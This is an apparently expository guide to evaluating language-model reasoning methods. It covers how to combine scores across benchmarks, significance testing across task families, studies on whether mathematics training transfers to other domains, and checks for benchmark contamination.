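A correction for multiple comparisons is needed if a significant gain on any one of the four benchmarks would count as a success. If the claim is that the method helps on all four, and the evaluator requires a significant gain on every one, the ordinary 5% threshold is enough because a single lucky result can't establish the claim.

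## Combining results from different task families

Testing a method on four benchmarks produces four score changes, but most readers want one number. To combine them, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark, and that decision can turn an apparent improvement into a loss.

### Three averages of the same results

Suppose a method gains 8 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH, makes no difference on StrategyQA and loses 3 points on LegalBench. There are at least three reasonable ways to average these results.

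| What counts equally | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark | (8 + 6 + 0 − 3)/4 | +2.75 |
| Each question | (8 × 1,319 + 6 × 5,000 + 0 × 2,780 − 3 × 91,200)/100,299 | −2.3 |
| Each task family | (7 + 0 − 3)/3 | +1.3 |

LegalBench supplies 91% of the questions, so the second average mostly reflects the LegalBench result. In the third average, GSM8K and MATH count as one family with a gain of 7 points.

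Weighting by questions would suit a user whose own work had the same mix of tasks, but a benchmark's size mostly reflects how easily researchers could collect questions. The average also depends on which benchmarks the evaluator shortens to save money. If they tested only 1,000 LegalBench questions and kept the other benchmarks whole, the question-weighted average would rise from −2.3 to +3.7.

*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), a leaderboard for models tested in Arabic, drew at most 1,000 questions from each subset to reduce this kind of imbalance. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for vision models, handles the imbalance by giving every dataset within a task the same weight, whatever its size, and then averaging over the tasks. The family average in the table is calculated the same way.

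### What each summary is good for

An evaluator can also report the worst family or count wins and losses.

| Summary | In the example | Useful for finding | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of gains by family | +7, 0, −3 | Where the method helps and where it hurts | Leave out a family |
| Equal weight per family | +1.3 | The average gain if every family matters equally | Split a favorable family in two |
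| Question weighting | −2.3 | The gain on work with the same mix of questions | Use large benchmarks where the method does well |
| Worst family | −3 | How much a user might lose | Leave out the worst family |
| Wins and losses | 1 win, 1 tie, 1 loss | How consistently the method helps | Add similar benchmarks with tiny gains |

The table of gains should always appear, because readers who know the number of questions can work out all the other summaries from it.

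In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) objects to averaging results across datasets because an excellent result on one can make up for poor results on the others. Demšar makes an exception for closely related problems, such as data on one disease from several institutions. By that reasoning, averaging GSM8K with MATH is safer than averaging either with LegalBench.

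*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a simple average favors tasks with more room for improvement, even though it weights every task equally. If a model already scores 97% on GSM8K, further gains on that benchmark can raise a four-benchmark average by at most 0.75 points.

*What are the best systems?* (2022) shows that multiplying one task's scores by a constant can change a ranking based on averages. Correcting for guessing rescales scores in this way, doubling every gain or loss on balanced yes/no questions. If all of LegalBench were of that type, its loss would become 6 points and the family average would fall from +1.3 to +0.3.

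The result for the worst family is worth reporting separately because a method can do real harm there. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) suggests that changes which improve one ability might impair others. But the lowest of several noisy results tends to be lower than the true effect. If a method had no effect and each of four measured gains had a standard error of 1.5 points, the lowest would still average about −1.5 points. The lowest result also tends to fall as more families are tested, so it should be reported with a margin of error and the number of families.

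Counts of wins and losses ignore the size of each gain. Counting only statistically significant wins, as some researchers do, discards evidence. Demšar gives the hypothetical example of one algorithm beating another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though luck could hardly explain the result.

In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) object to the same practice because it also produces false wins when evaluators don't correct for multiple comparisons. They recommend testing whether a method is better on at least *u* of *N* datasets. To allow for related datasets, the evaluator multiplies the *u*th smallest *p*-value by *N* − *u* + 1.

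For the *p*-values in the earlier example of Holm's method (0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20), this gives:

- at least one benchmark: 4 × 0.004 = 0.016
- at least two: 3 × 0.015 = 0.045
- at least three: 2 × 0.03 = 0.06

The evaluator can therefore claim an improvement on at least two of the four benchmarks, but not on three.

### How leaderboards combine scores

Ranking models on a leaderboard raises the same problem. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) combined GSM8K, MATH and five LegalBench tasks with tests of medicine, translation and other subjects. They thought it dubious to average different metrics, so they used the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another, averaged over the tests. GPT-4 came first overall, but other models beat it on several tests.

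*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) also questions averaging different metrics and instead proposes voting rules that treat each task as a voter. These approaches are more useful for comparing many methods than for testing one. When a method is compared only with its baseline, the mean win rate is just the share of benchmarks on which the method wins.

Rankings can be harder to game than averages. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. It assumes that training on a task would raise the model's score on that task to 100% and leave its other scores unchanged. The table gives the median number of tasks across models. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks.

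| Leaderboard | Tasks | Needed under a plain average | Needed under mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 13 | 22 |

A few very large gains can raise an average, whereas a high win rate requires good results on most tasks. However, a model's win rate changes when someone adds or removes other models, and tiny differences in score can change it substantially. Gordienko and colleagues report that, for these reasons, a newer HELM leaderboard returned to plain averages in 2025.

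Another option is to prefer whichever of two methods wins on more families, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose the methods rank A, B, C in mathematics; B, C, A in commonsense; and C, A, B in law. Then A beats B on two families, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) identifies conditions under which majority voting avoids such problems. One is that the candidates (here, methods) can be placed on a line so that every voter (here, a task family) has a favorite point and ranks candidates lower the further they are from it. Families on which very different methods do best may not meet that condition.

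Some recent proposals estimate a single underlying ability instead. In June 2025 Stanford CRFM, which developed HELM, described scoring with the Rasch model, in which a model's chance of answering correctly depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty. Evaluators can then use fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones for each model. When all models answer the same questions, however, this method ranks them in the same order as their average scores, so it does not determine how to weight different task families.

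Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. It measures broad capability rather than specific skills, so it is poorly suited to evaluating a method that improves results in mathematics but worsens them in law.

### The same choice inside LegalBench

A LegalBench score is itself an average over tasks, and 118 of the 162 tasks involve interpretation. Suppose the 3-point loss in the example is made up as follows.

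| Type of reasoning | Tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | +2 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | 0 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | +5 |
| Interpretation | 118 | −5 |
| Rhetorical-understanding | 10 | +1 |

If each task type counts equally, the average is +0.6 instead of −3. The method does no harm on four of the five types, but there are so many interpretation tasks that their 5-point loss makes the overall average negative. That loss still matters to a lawyer who reviews contracts.

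The choice of weights changes which model ranks higher in the results Guha and colleagues published in 2023. Claude-1 beats GPT-3.5 66.3% to 64.9% when each task type has equal weight, but GPT-3.5 wins 70.6% to 67.1% when each task has equal weight, because it was better at interpretation. An evaluator should report the types separately and choose the weights for any overall score before seeing the results.

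### Testing whether two gains differ

A significant gain in one task family and a non-significant gain in another do not show that a method works better in the first, although this is a common inference. Suppose the gain is 3.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 1.2, and 2.0 points on StrategyQA, with a standard error of 1.5. Dividing each gain by its standard error gives *z* = 2.5 and *z* = 1.3, so only the first is significant. But the gains differ by just 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

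The evaluator has to test the difference itself. When the two benchmarks contain separate questions, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Suppose the gains were 6.0 and 1.0 points, with the same standard errors as before:

- difference = 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0
- standard error = √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.92
- *z* = 5.0/1.92 = 2.6

This is above 1.96, so there is good evidence that the method helps more on GSM8K. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

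An evaluator who tests several task families and then picks out the largest and smallest gains to compare will exaggerate the difference between families. It is better to choose the comparison before seeing the results, for example by comparing the family used to develop the method with each of the others. If the method is a training recipe, the evaluator should also repeat the training, because chance variation in a single run can affect the gains on every benchmark.

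A method may gain significantly more points on one benchmark than on another because the first had more room for improvement, rather than because the method suits that kind of reasoning better. Comparing relative gains only partly corrects for this.

### Why more questions cannot replace more families

Adding questions to a benchmark makes the estimated gain on that benchmark more precise, but it does not show what would happen in an untested task family. For a claim about reasoning in general, the sample size is the number of families tested. Demšar similarly says that when a claim covers many datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets, however many examples each one contains.

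Suppose an evaluator had unlimited questions and could measure the gains in three families exactly, as +7, 0 and −3 points. The average gain would be 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. If the three families are treated as a random sample, the standard error of the average is 5.1/√3 = 3.0. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, so the average gain over all families could be anywhere from about −11 to +14. If gains continued to vary this much, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would require nearly 30 families.

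Even that calculation is optimistic, because nobody has a list of all reasoning tasks to sample from at random. Researchers use the benchmarks that exist, and these tend to have answers that are easy to check.

Four wins out of four are not conclusive either. If a method were as likely to lose as to win in each family, it would win all four by luck 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. It would win five out of five 3.1% of the time, and Demšar's table for the sign test starts at five datasets, all of which must be wins. The table's caption describes a two-sided test, but that would require six out of six. Demšar generally prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also considers the relative sizes of the gains, but with four families its one-sided p-value can't fall below 6.25% either.

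Counting related tasks separately makes the sample look larger than it is. When Guha and colleagues tested for differences between models, they treated each task in a category as one observation. This gave them 17 observations for issue-spotting, but 16 came from the same online forum. GPT-3.5 beat Claude-1 on 12 of those 16 tasks, while Claude-1 won on the only task from another source. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about issue-spotting on material from that forum, but very little about issue-spotting elsewhere.

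Results from four benchmarks can still support firm conclusions about those four. The test that Dror and colleagues recommend suits this purpose because it estimates how many of the tested datasets show a real improvement. It does not predict results on other datasets.

### A model results table

The table below lays out the example so readers can check it. It assumes a small model, a voting baseline that uses the same number of model calls, and 20 questions from each LegalBench task. The last column gives the share of answers the extractor could not parse.

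| Family | Benchmark | Questions | Baseline | Method | Gain, with 95% margin | Unparsed, baseline / method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 1,319 | 71.0% | 79.0% | +8.0 ± 2.4 | 0.8% / 0.6% |
| Mathematics | MATH | 5,000 | 42.0% | 48.0% | +6.0 ± 1.2 | 2.1% / 1.9% |
| General knowledge | StrategyQA, labelled questions | 2,290 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0.0 ± 1.6 | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| Law | LegalBench, all tasks | 3,240 | 66.0% | 63.0% | −3.0 ± 1.6 | 1.0% / 1.2% |
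| Law | Interpretation tasks only | 2,360 | 67.0% | 62.0% | −5.0 ± 1.9 | 0.9% / 1.1% |
| Law | All other LegalBench tasks | 880 | 63.3% | 65.7% | +2.4 ± 2.9 | 1.3% / 1.5% |

The average gain in mathematics is 7.0 ± 1.3 points. It exceeds the gain on StrategyQA by 7.0 ± 2.1 points and the gain on LegalBench by 10.0 ± 2.1 points. These differences are much larger than chance would explain, and parsing failures are too rare to account for them.

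These results would justify this summary: "Compared with a vote using the same number of calls, the method raised this model's accuracy by 8 and 6 points on two mathematics benchmarks, had no clear effect on StrategyQA, and lowered accuracy by 3 points on LegalBench, where the losses came from interpretation tasks."

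## Whether training on mathematics improves other reasoning

Unlike a prompt, which has no effect once removed, training changes the model itself. Training on mathematics can therefore help or harm a model on any kind of question, including questions that need little reasoning. Two careful studies from 2025 seem to disagree about which happens, though their results on individual benchmarks agree more than their conclusions do. In one, a model trained only on mathematics problems also got better at programming, science and even conversation. In the other, most models trained in much the same way lost accuracy outside the subjects they trained on.

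### Two ways to train

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example solutions. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token in an example. The examples often come from a stronger model, called the teacher, and researchers usually keep only those that reach the right answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the reward for each attempt with the average over several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average, so it becomes more likely, and each wrong attempt is 0.25 below it,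 so it becomes less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning plausibly disturbs a model's other abilities less than imitation does, because it strengthens solutions the model already produces some of the time, whereas imitation can push the model towards wording it would never have used.

### One model trained both ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics improves other reasoning in Qwen3-14B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They used about 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. For reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded only for a correct final answer.

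They tested the resulting models on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning and four that they class as non-reasoning. The other reasoning benchmarks include ACPBench, which covers planning, and HeadQA, which uses questions from exams for health-care specialists. The non-reasoning benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions in a conversation about a passage (CoQA), answer questions about the timing of everyday events (MC-TACO), follow precise instructions (IFEval) and spot made-up information (HaluEval).

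| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 13.0% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
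| ACPBench | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| HeadQA | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| CoQA | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% | 66.1% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores, although the rise on IFEval is too small to mean much. Both kinds of imitation lowered seven of them, including OlympiadBench, which is a mathematics benchmark. But the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was 50 times higher for imitation, and a lower rate might have hurt the scores less.

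### A transfer score that depends on one benchmark

To sum up results like these, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For each benchmark they calculate the relative gain:

(score after training − score before)/score before

They average the relative gains within each group of benchmarks, then divide:

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tasks/average relative gain in mathematics

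An index above zero means that the other tasks improved along with mathematics, and an index of 100 means that they improved by the same proportion. The highest index in the controlled study is +741.5, for other reasoning after imitation with thinking off. This is a strange result for a model that got worse on two of the four benchmarks concerned. The calculation shows where it comes from:

- **Mathematics:** the relative gains are +23.1%, +39.8%, +27.8% and −18.6%, which average +18.0%.
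- **Other reasoning:** the relative gains are +14.3% on GPQA, −20.9% on LiveCodeBench, +547.7% on ACPBench and −6.9% on HeadQA, which average +133.5%.
- **Index:** 100 × 133.5/18.0 is about 742, or 741.5 without rounding.

Nearly all of the average relative gain on other reasoning comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The small gain in mathematics then made the index larger. Without ACPBench, the average relative gain is −4.5% and the index is about −25.

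Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions in ACPBench. The raw model's score of 10.7% is very low for multiple choice, probably because it was failing to answer in the expected form. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 69%, so the rise is little evidence of which kind transfers better.

| Training | Index for other reasoning | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|
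| Reinforcement learning | +83.9 | +15.0 |
| Imitation, thinking on | +85.7 | −0.5 |
| Imitation, thinking off | +741.5 | −24.9 |

These figures come from the benchmark scores. The paper reports +79.6 and +68.6 for the first two rows, which do not match them. It also reports an average of 60.0% for the reinforcement-learning version on the four other reasoning benchmarks, but those scores average 51.0%.

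Both kinds of imitation have a higher index than reinforcement learning when ACPBench is included, but only reinforcement learning has a positive index without that benchmark. The recalculation therefore supports the paper's main conclusion better than the printed index does, though the transfer appears much smaller.

Dividing by the mathematics gain causes another problem, because a large gain can make a large loss elsewhere look small. On the non-reasoning benchmarks, imitation lowered the average score from 45.7% to 21.1% with thinking on and to 29.0% with thinking off. The version with thinking on lost more accuracy but has a much better index (−41.2 against −250.2) because it gained far more in mathematics. Listing the gain on each benchmark in percentage points avoids both problems.

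### How much imitation harms a model

Huan and colleagues also evaluated models that other groups had released. In their main comparison, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while four of the five trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of only −6.8, but its IFEval score fell by 24 points.

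The two groups had different starting points, however. All five reinforcement-learning models began as raw models, while seven of the nine imitation models had already been trained to follow instructions, so their scores had further to fall. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7% through imitation, and SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4% through reinforcement learning, so they ended less than a point apart. Starting points don't explain everything, since the same two models ended at 0.1% and 28.9% on HaluEval.

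The controlled study avoids this problem because every version began as the same raw model. But the version trained by imitation may have scored low without having forgotten anything. Huan and colleagues also tested the official instruction-following version of Qwen3-14B, which scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off and 42.9% with thinking on. Its HaluEval score fell from 70.7% to 5.5%. Turning on thinking can't erase what a model knows, so these tests seem to penalise long deliberation, perhaps because the scoring program treats it as part of the answer. The version that imitated a thinking teacher scored almost the same as the official model in thinking mode.

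In one example, a user asks for a resignation email and tells the model to begin by repeating the request, with nothing before it. The reinforcement-learning version does so. The imitation version begins "Okay, so I need to write an email", reasons in circles for more than 3,000 tokens, and stops in mid-sentence without writing the email. It failed because it did not stop reasoning, so better handling of the thinking text might fix part of the problem. But this can't fully explain the imitation version's poor results, because the version that imitated answers without thinking did almost as badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

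Reinforcement learning left the model closer to its original behaviour than imitation did. Huan and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. On IFEval, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation with thinking off. They left out the optional penalty for moving away from the original model, so that penalty cannot explain the difference.

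### Eighteen models outside their training subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. It compared each of 18 released models with the model it started from, using 16 benchmarks that included GSM8K, MATH-500 and LegalBench. The benchmarks were divided into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which covers law, medicine, finance and checking statements against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

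A few extreme results strongly affect both averages. Two versions of a programming model called Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in their own domain, while the other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points in theirs. The smaller version's score on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, rose from 0.5% to 76.8%. A programming model that starts this low is probably not presenting its answers correctly.

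Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The median change was +1.7 points inside the training domains and −2.5 outside them, and 12 of the 18 models lost accuracy outside them. The pattern Hu and colleagues describe therefore still holds, but the gap shrinks from 6.1 points to 4.2.

On LegalBench, nine models improved and nine got worse. The average change was −7.7 points, but the median was almost zero. Four models lost between 27 and 44 points and ended between 17.5% and 33.9%. Guessing would have scored higher, so these four were probably failing to produce usable labels. None of them had been trained on mathematics alone. The five models trained only on mathematics changed by between −2.8 and +1.1 points, which is little evidence that such training helps or harms legal reasoning.

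One of the four was the smaller Absolute Zero model, which lost 44 points on LegalBench but gained 69 on GSM8K and 53 on TabFact, the table-checking benchmark. Its overall score outside programming still fell by 23.3 points, presumably because Hu and colleagues weight benchmarks by question count and LegalBench has so many questions.

### Three runs with one subject each

Most of the 18 models differed in several ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three models themselves. They started each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate the long solutions of a much larger one, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table shows results for seven of the benchmarks.

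| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| LegalBench | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
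| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Training on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.1 points overall and lowered it in other subjects by 1.8 points. The loss came mainly from finance, where the score fell by 7.3 points, and from one of the two medical benchmarks, where it fell by 2.8. Scores rose on six of the seven programming benchmarks. The LegalBench score barely changed, whichever subject the model trained on.

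Training on knowledge questions lowered accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks, even though the model's rewards rose by 71% during training. Hu and colleagues conclude that such questions have too little in common for training on some to help with others. An evaluator who puts law, medicine and finance into a single "knowledge" family would therefore group tasks that respond differently to training.

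The gap also grew with more training. After 100 steps on mathematics, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. Someone who tests only the final model can't see whether an earlier version offered a better trade-off.

Hu and colleagues got a different result in a further run, in which they trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics. The model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. They still count this as weak generalization because the gap between the two gains was about 5 points, as in their main run. This standard is demanding, since a gain elsewhere can be real even if it is smaller than the gain in mathematics.

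The Llama gain may not reflect reasoning either. Accuracy on one medical benchmark rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, and mathematics problems can hardly have taught the model that much medicine. The model more likely learned to give answers that the scoring program could parse. Its score fell by 16.6 points on MBPP and by 0.2 points on LegalBench.

### Improving at MATH without studying mathematics

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tests the reverse effect, whether training on other subjects improves mathematics. The researchers trained the raw model Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The puzzle set contained 36 other types of task. The table shows the gain in percentage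 points from the first training step to the last.

| Training data | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The MATH-500 score rose by roughly 20 points whichever data the model trained on. Training on puzzles about liars raised it almost as much as training on mathematics. Each run began with the same model, but the starting scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, so the differences between the first three rows may be partly chance.

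Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles can't have taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that its original training already included a lot of mathematics, and that training on any of the four datasets helped it apply that mathematics. It may also have learned to finish its solutions and present the answers clearly. In either case, a large gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a raw model learned new mathematics, or that a method carried over from another subject.

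The results for logic and puzzles were very different. Training on mathematics brought the model to 30.3% on the logic test, while training on logic brought it to 97.7%. Training on science would appear to transfer strongly if the model were tested only on MATH-500, but hardly at all if it were tested only on the logic problems. The GPQA results are harder to interpret because the scores started at about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

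The effect of mathematics training also depended on whether it came before or after science training. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. The mathematics-first model also scored higher on mathematics, at 83.3% compared with 77.8%. Developers often train a model in several stages, so an evaluator should report the earlier stages as well as the one under test.

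### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. In the controlled study by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning began with a base model, which could improve on almost any benchmark by learning to write out its steps and finish with a clear answer. The small model that Hu and colleagues used in their main runs already wrote long solutions, so it had less to gain. But the two models also differed about ninefold in size, and neither study separates the effect of size from that of earlier training.

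The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Huan and colleagues used science, programming, planning and health care to represent other reasoning, while law, finance and tables made up much of the weight in the other study. Where the tasks overlap, the results are similar. Mathematics training raised LiveCodeBench scores in both studies, by 10.9 and 2.8 points. Scores on the three medical benchmarks in the main runs changed by +2.6, +2.0 and −2.8 points.

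The size of the transfer depends partly on how it is measured. Applying the Transferability Index to Hu and colleagues' mathematics training run gives about +207 for programming and −67 for knowledge questions. Much of the programming figure comes from a benchmark on which accuracy rose from 2.4% to 3.4%, a 1-point gain that counts as 42%. Another programming benchmark has to be left out because its score before training was zero. Under any measure, though, the model improved at programming and got worse on knowledge questions, so whether its training "transferred" depends on which of these a study includes.

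In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the reinforcement-learning model released by Huan and colleagues on chat and writing. It scored lower than the official instruction-following version of Qwen3-14B on both Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests (76.9 compared with 86.3), and WritingBench (1.2 compared with 7.2). This does not contradict the original finding, because Zeng and colleagues give no scores for the raw model, and mathematics training may have improved it without bringing it up to the official version's level.

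A more informative test in the same paper compares two ways of training the raw model Qwen3-8B-Base. The first version trained only on mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. The second also trained on ordinary user requests, with another model scoring its responses. After the same number of training steps, the two versions were within about a point of each other on MATH-500 and GPQA, but the second led by 13.3 points on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests.

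These studies suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves programming and can improve science, particularly in a raw model, but they show no clear benefit in law. Neither of the two main studies tested StrategyQA. The closest task they tested was MC-TACO, on which the reinforcement-learning model gained 6.3 points.

### How papers on new methods test transfer

Papers that propose a training method usually include a much smaller check. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 70B to examine its own solutions step by step and correct them. They trained one version on GSM8K and another on MATH, then tested both on StrategyQA.

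| How the model answers StrategyQA | Untrained | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| One answer, revised after self-checking | not reported | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Vote among 96 answers | not reported | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Vote after discarding answers that fail the check | not reported | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The best score is 4.3 points above the untrained model's, but that gain comes from training combined with a vote among 96 answers and a check on each one. Training alone added 1.3 or 1.8 points. Even if the test used all 2,290 labelled questions, the margin of error for a difference between two separate scores would be about 2.5 points, which is larger than either of those gains.

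The most important missing figure is the untrained model's accuracy on StrategyQA with voting among 96 answers. Zheng and colleagues report this figure for GSM8K, where voting alone raised the untrained model's accuracy from 89.6% to 94.1%. The full method reached 95.4%, so voting accounts for 4.5 of the 5.8 points gained. Voting might also explain much of the gain on StrategyQA.

Results were mixed on AGIEval, a second benchmark outside GSM8K and MATH, which collects exams including law school admission tests and mathematics competitions. The untrained model scored 56.6%, the version trained on MATH scored 59.8%, and the version trained on GSM8K scored 54.7%. The paper describes its models as generally showing "robust generalization", which is too strong for results that suggest small gains on StrategyQA and a possible loss on AGIEval after training on GSM8K.

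Other papers hardly test outside mathematics. In *LightReasoner*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a strong model and a weak one predict the next token at the same points in GSM8K solutions, then trained the strong model to favour the tokens on which it differed most from the weak one. They tested the trained model on six mathematics benchmarks and the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, and list this narrow scope as a limitation.

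Their results also depend heavily on the starting model. Average accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but by only 0.1 for the version already trained to follow instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.7 points, while its instruction-following version lost 0.5. On the MMLU questions, the two instruction-following models lost 2.2 and 1.5 points. Someone who wants to know whether such a method improves reasoning in the models people use should therefore test it on an instruction-following model.

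## Checking whether a method is fitted to one benchmark or family

A method can raise a model's GSM8K score without improving its reasoning in general. The model may have memorized the questions. The method may suit the format of GSM8K problems, for instance because its prompt imitates their layout. Or it may help only with arithmetic word problems. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by measuring the gain again on questions that differ more and more from the originals. The table gives idealized gains, in percentage points, for four methods that all gain 10 points on the original test.

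| Test questions | Memorized questions | Fitted to the benchmark's form | Fitted to one family | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Newly written, same style | 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Equally hard, different wording or layout | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Other task families | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

The comparison has to use gains over the baseline because memorization also raises the baseline score. Suppose a model memorized the answers to 30% of the GSM8K questions during its original training. The baseline already gets those right, so a method that adds 10 points on new questions would add only about 7 on GSM8K. Contamination would then make a useful method look weaker than it is.

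### Why lower accuracy on altered questions is ambiguous

Most published tests measure how much accuracy falls when the questions change. Accuracy may fall because the model memorized the original questions, because it depends on their form, or because the new questions are harder.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a question deliberately made harder. In the original, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × $0.60 + 50 × $0.50 = $31. In a longer version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills above $10 get a 25% discount. The same call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on the longer version, whether or not it has seen the original.

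Changing only the numbers can have the same effect, since models make more mistakes with larger ones. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the old and new questions are equally hard. The best evidence comes from solvers that cannot have memorized either set, such as models older than the benchmark, or people.

### Newly written questions

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made the most careful check for fitting to one benchmark in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They worked at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and had people write a new test, GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. The researchers discarded about a third of the 2,108 drafts because a second person reached a different answer, then selected 1,205 problems whose answers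 were about as large as those in GSM8K.

They checked the match in three ways:

- **Appearance.** People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- **Human difficulty.** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones.
- **Old models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which came too early to have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

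Models scored up to about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Most versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of smaller models, did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

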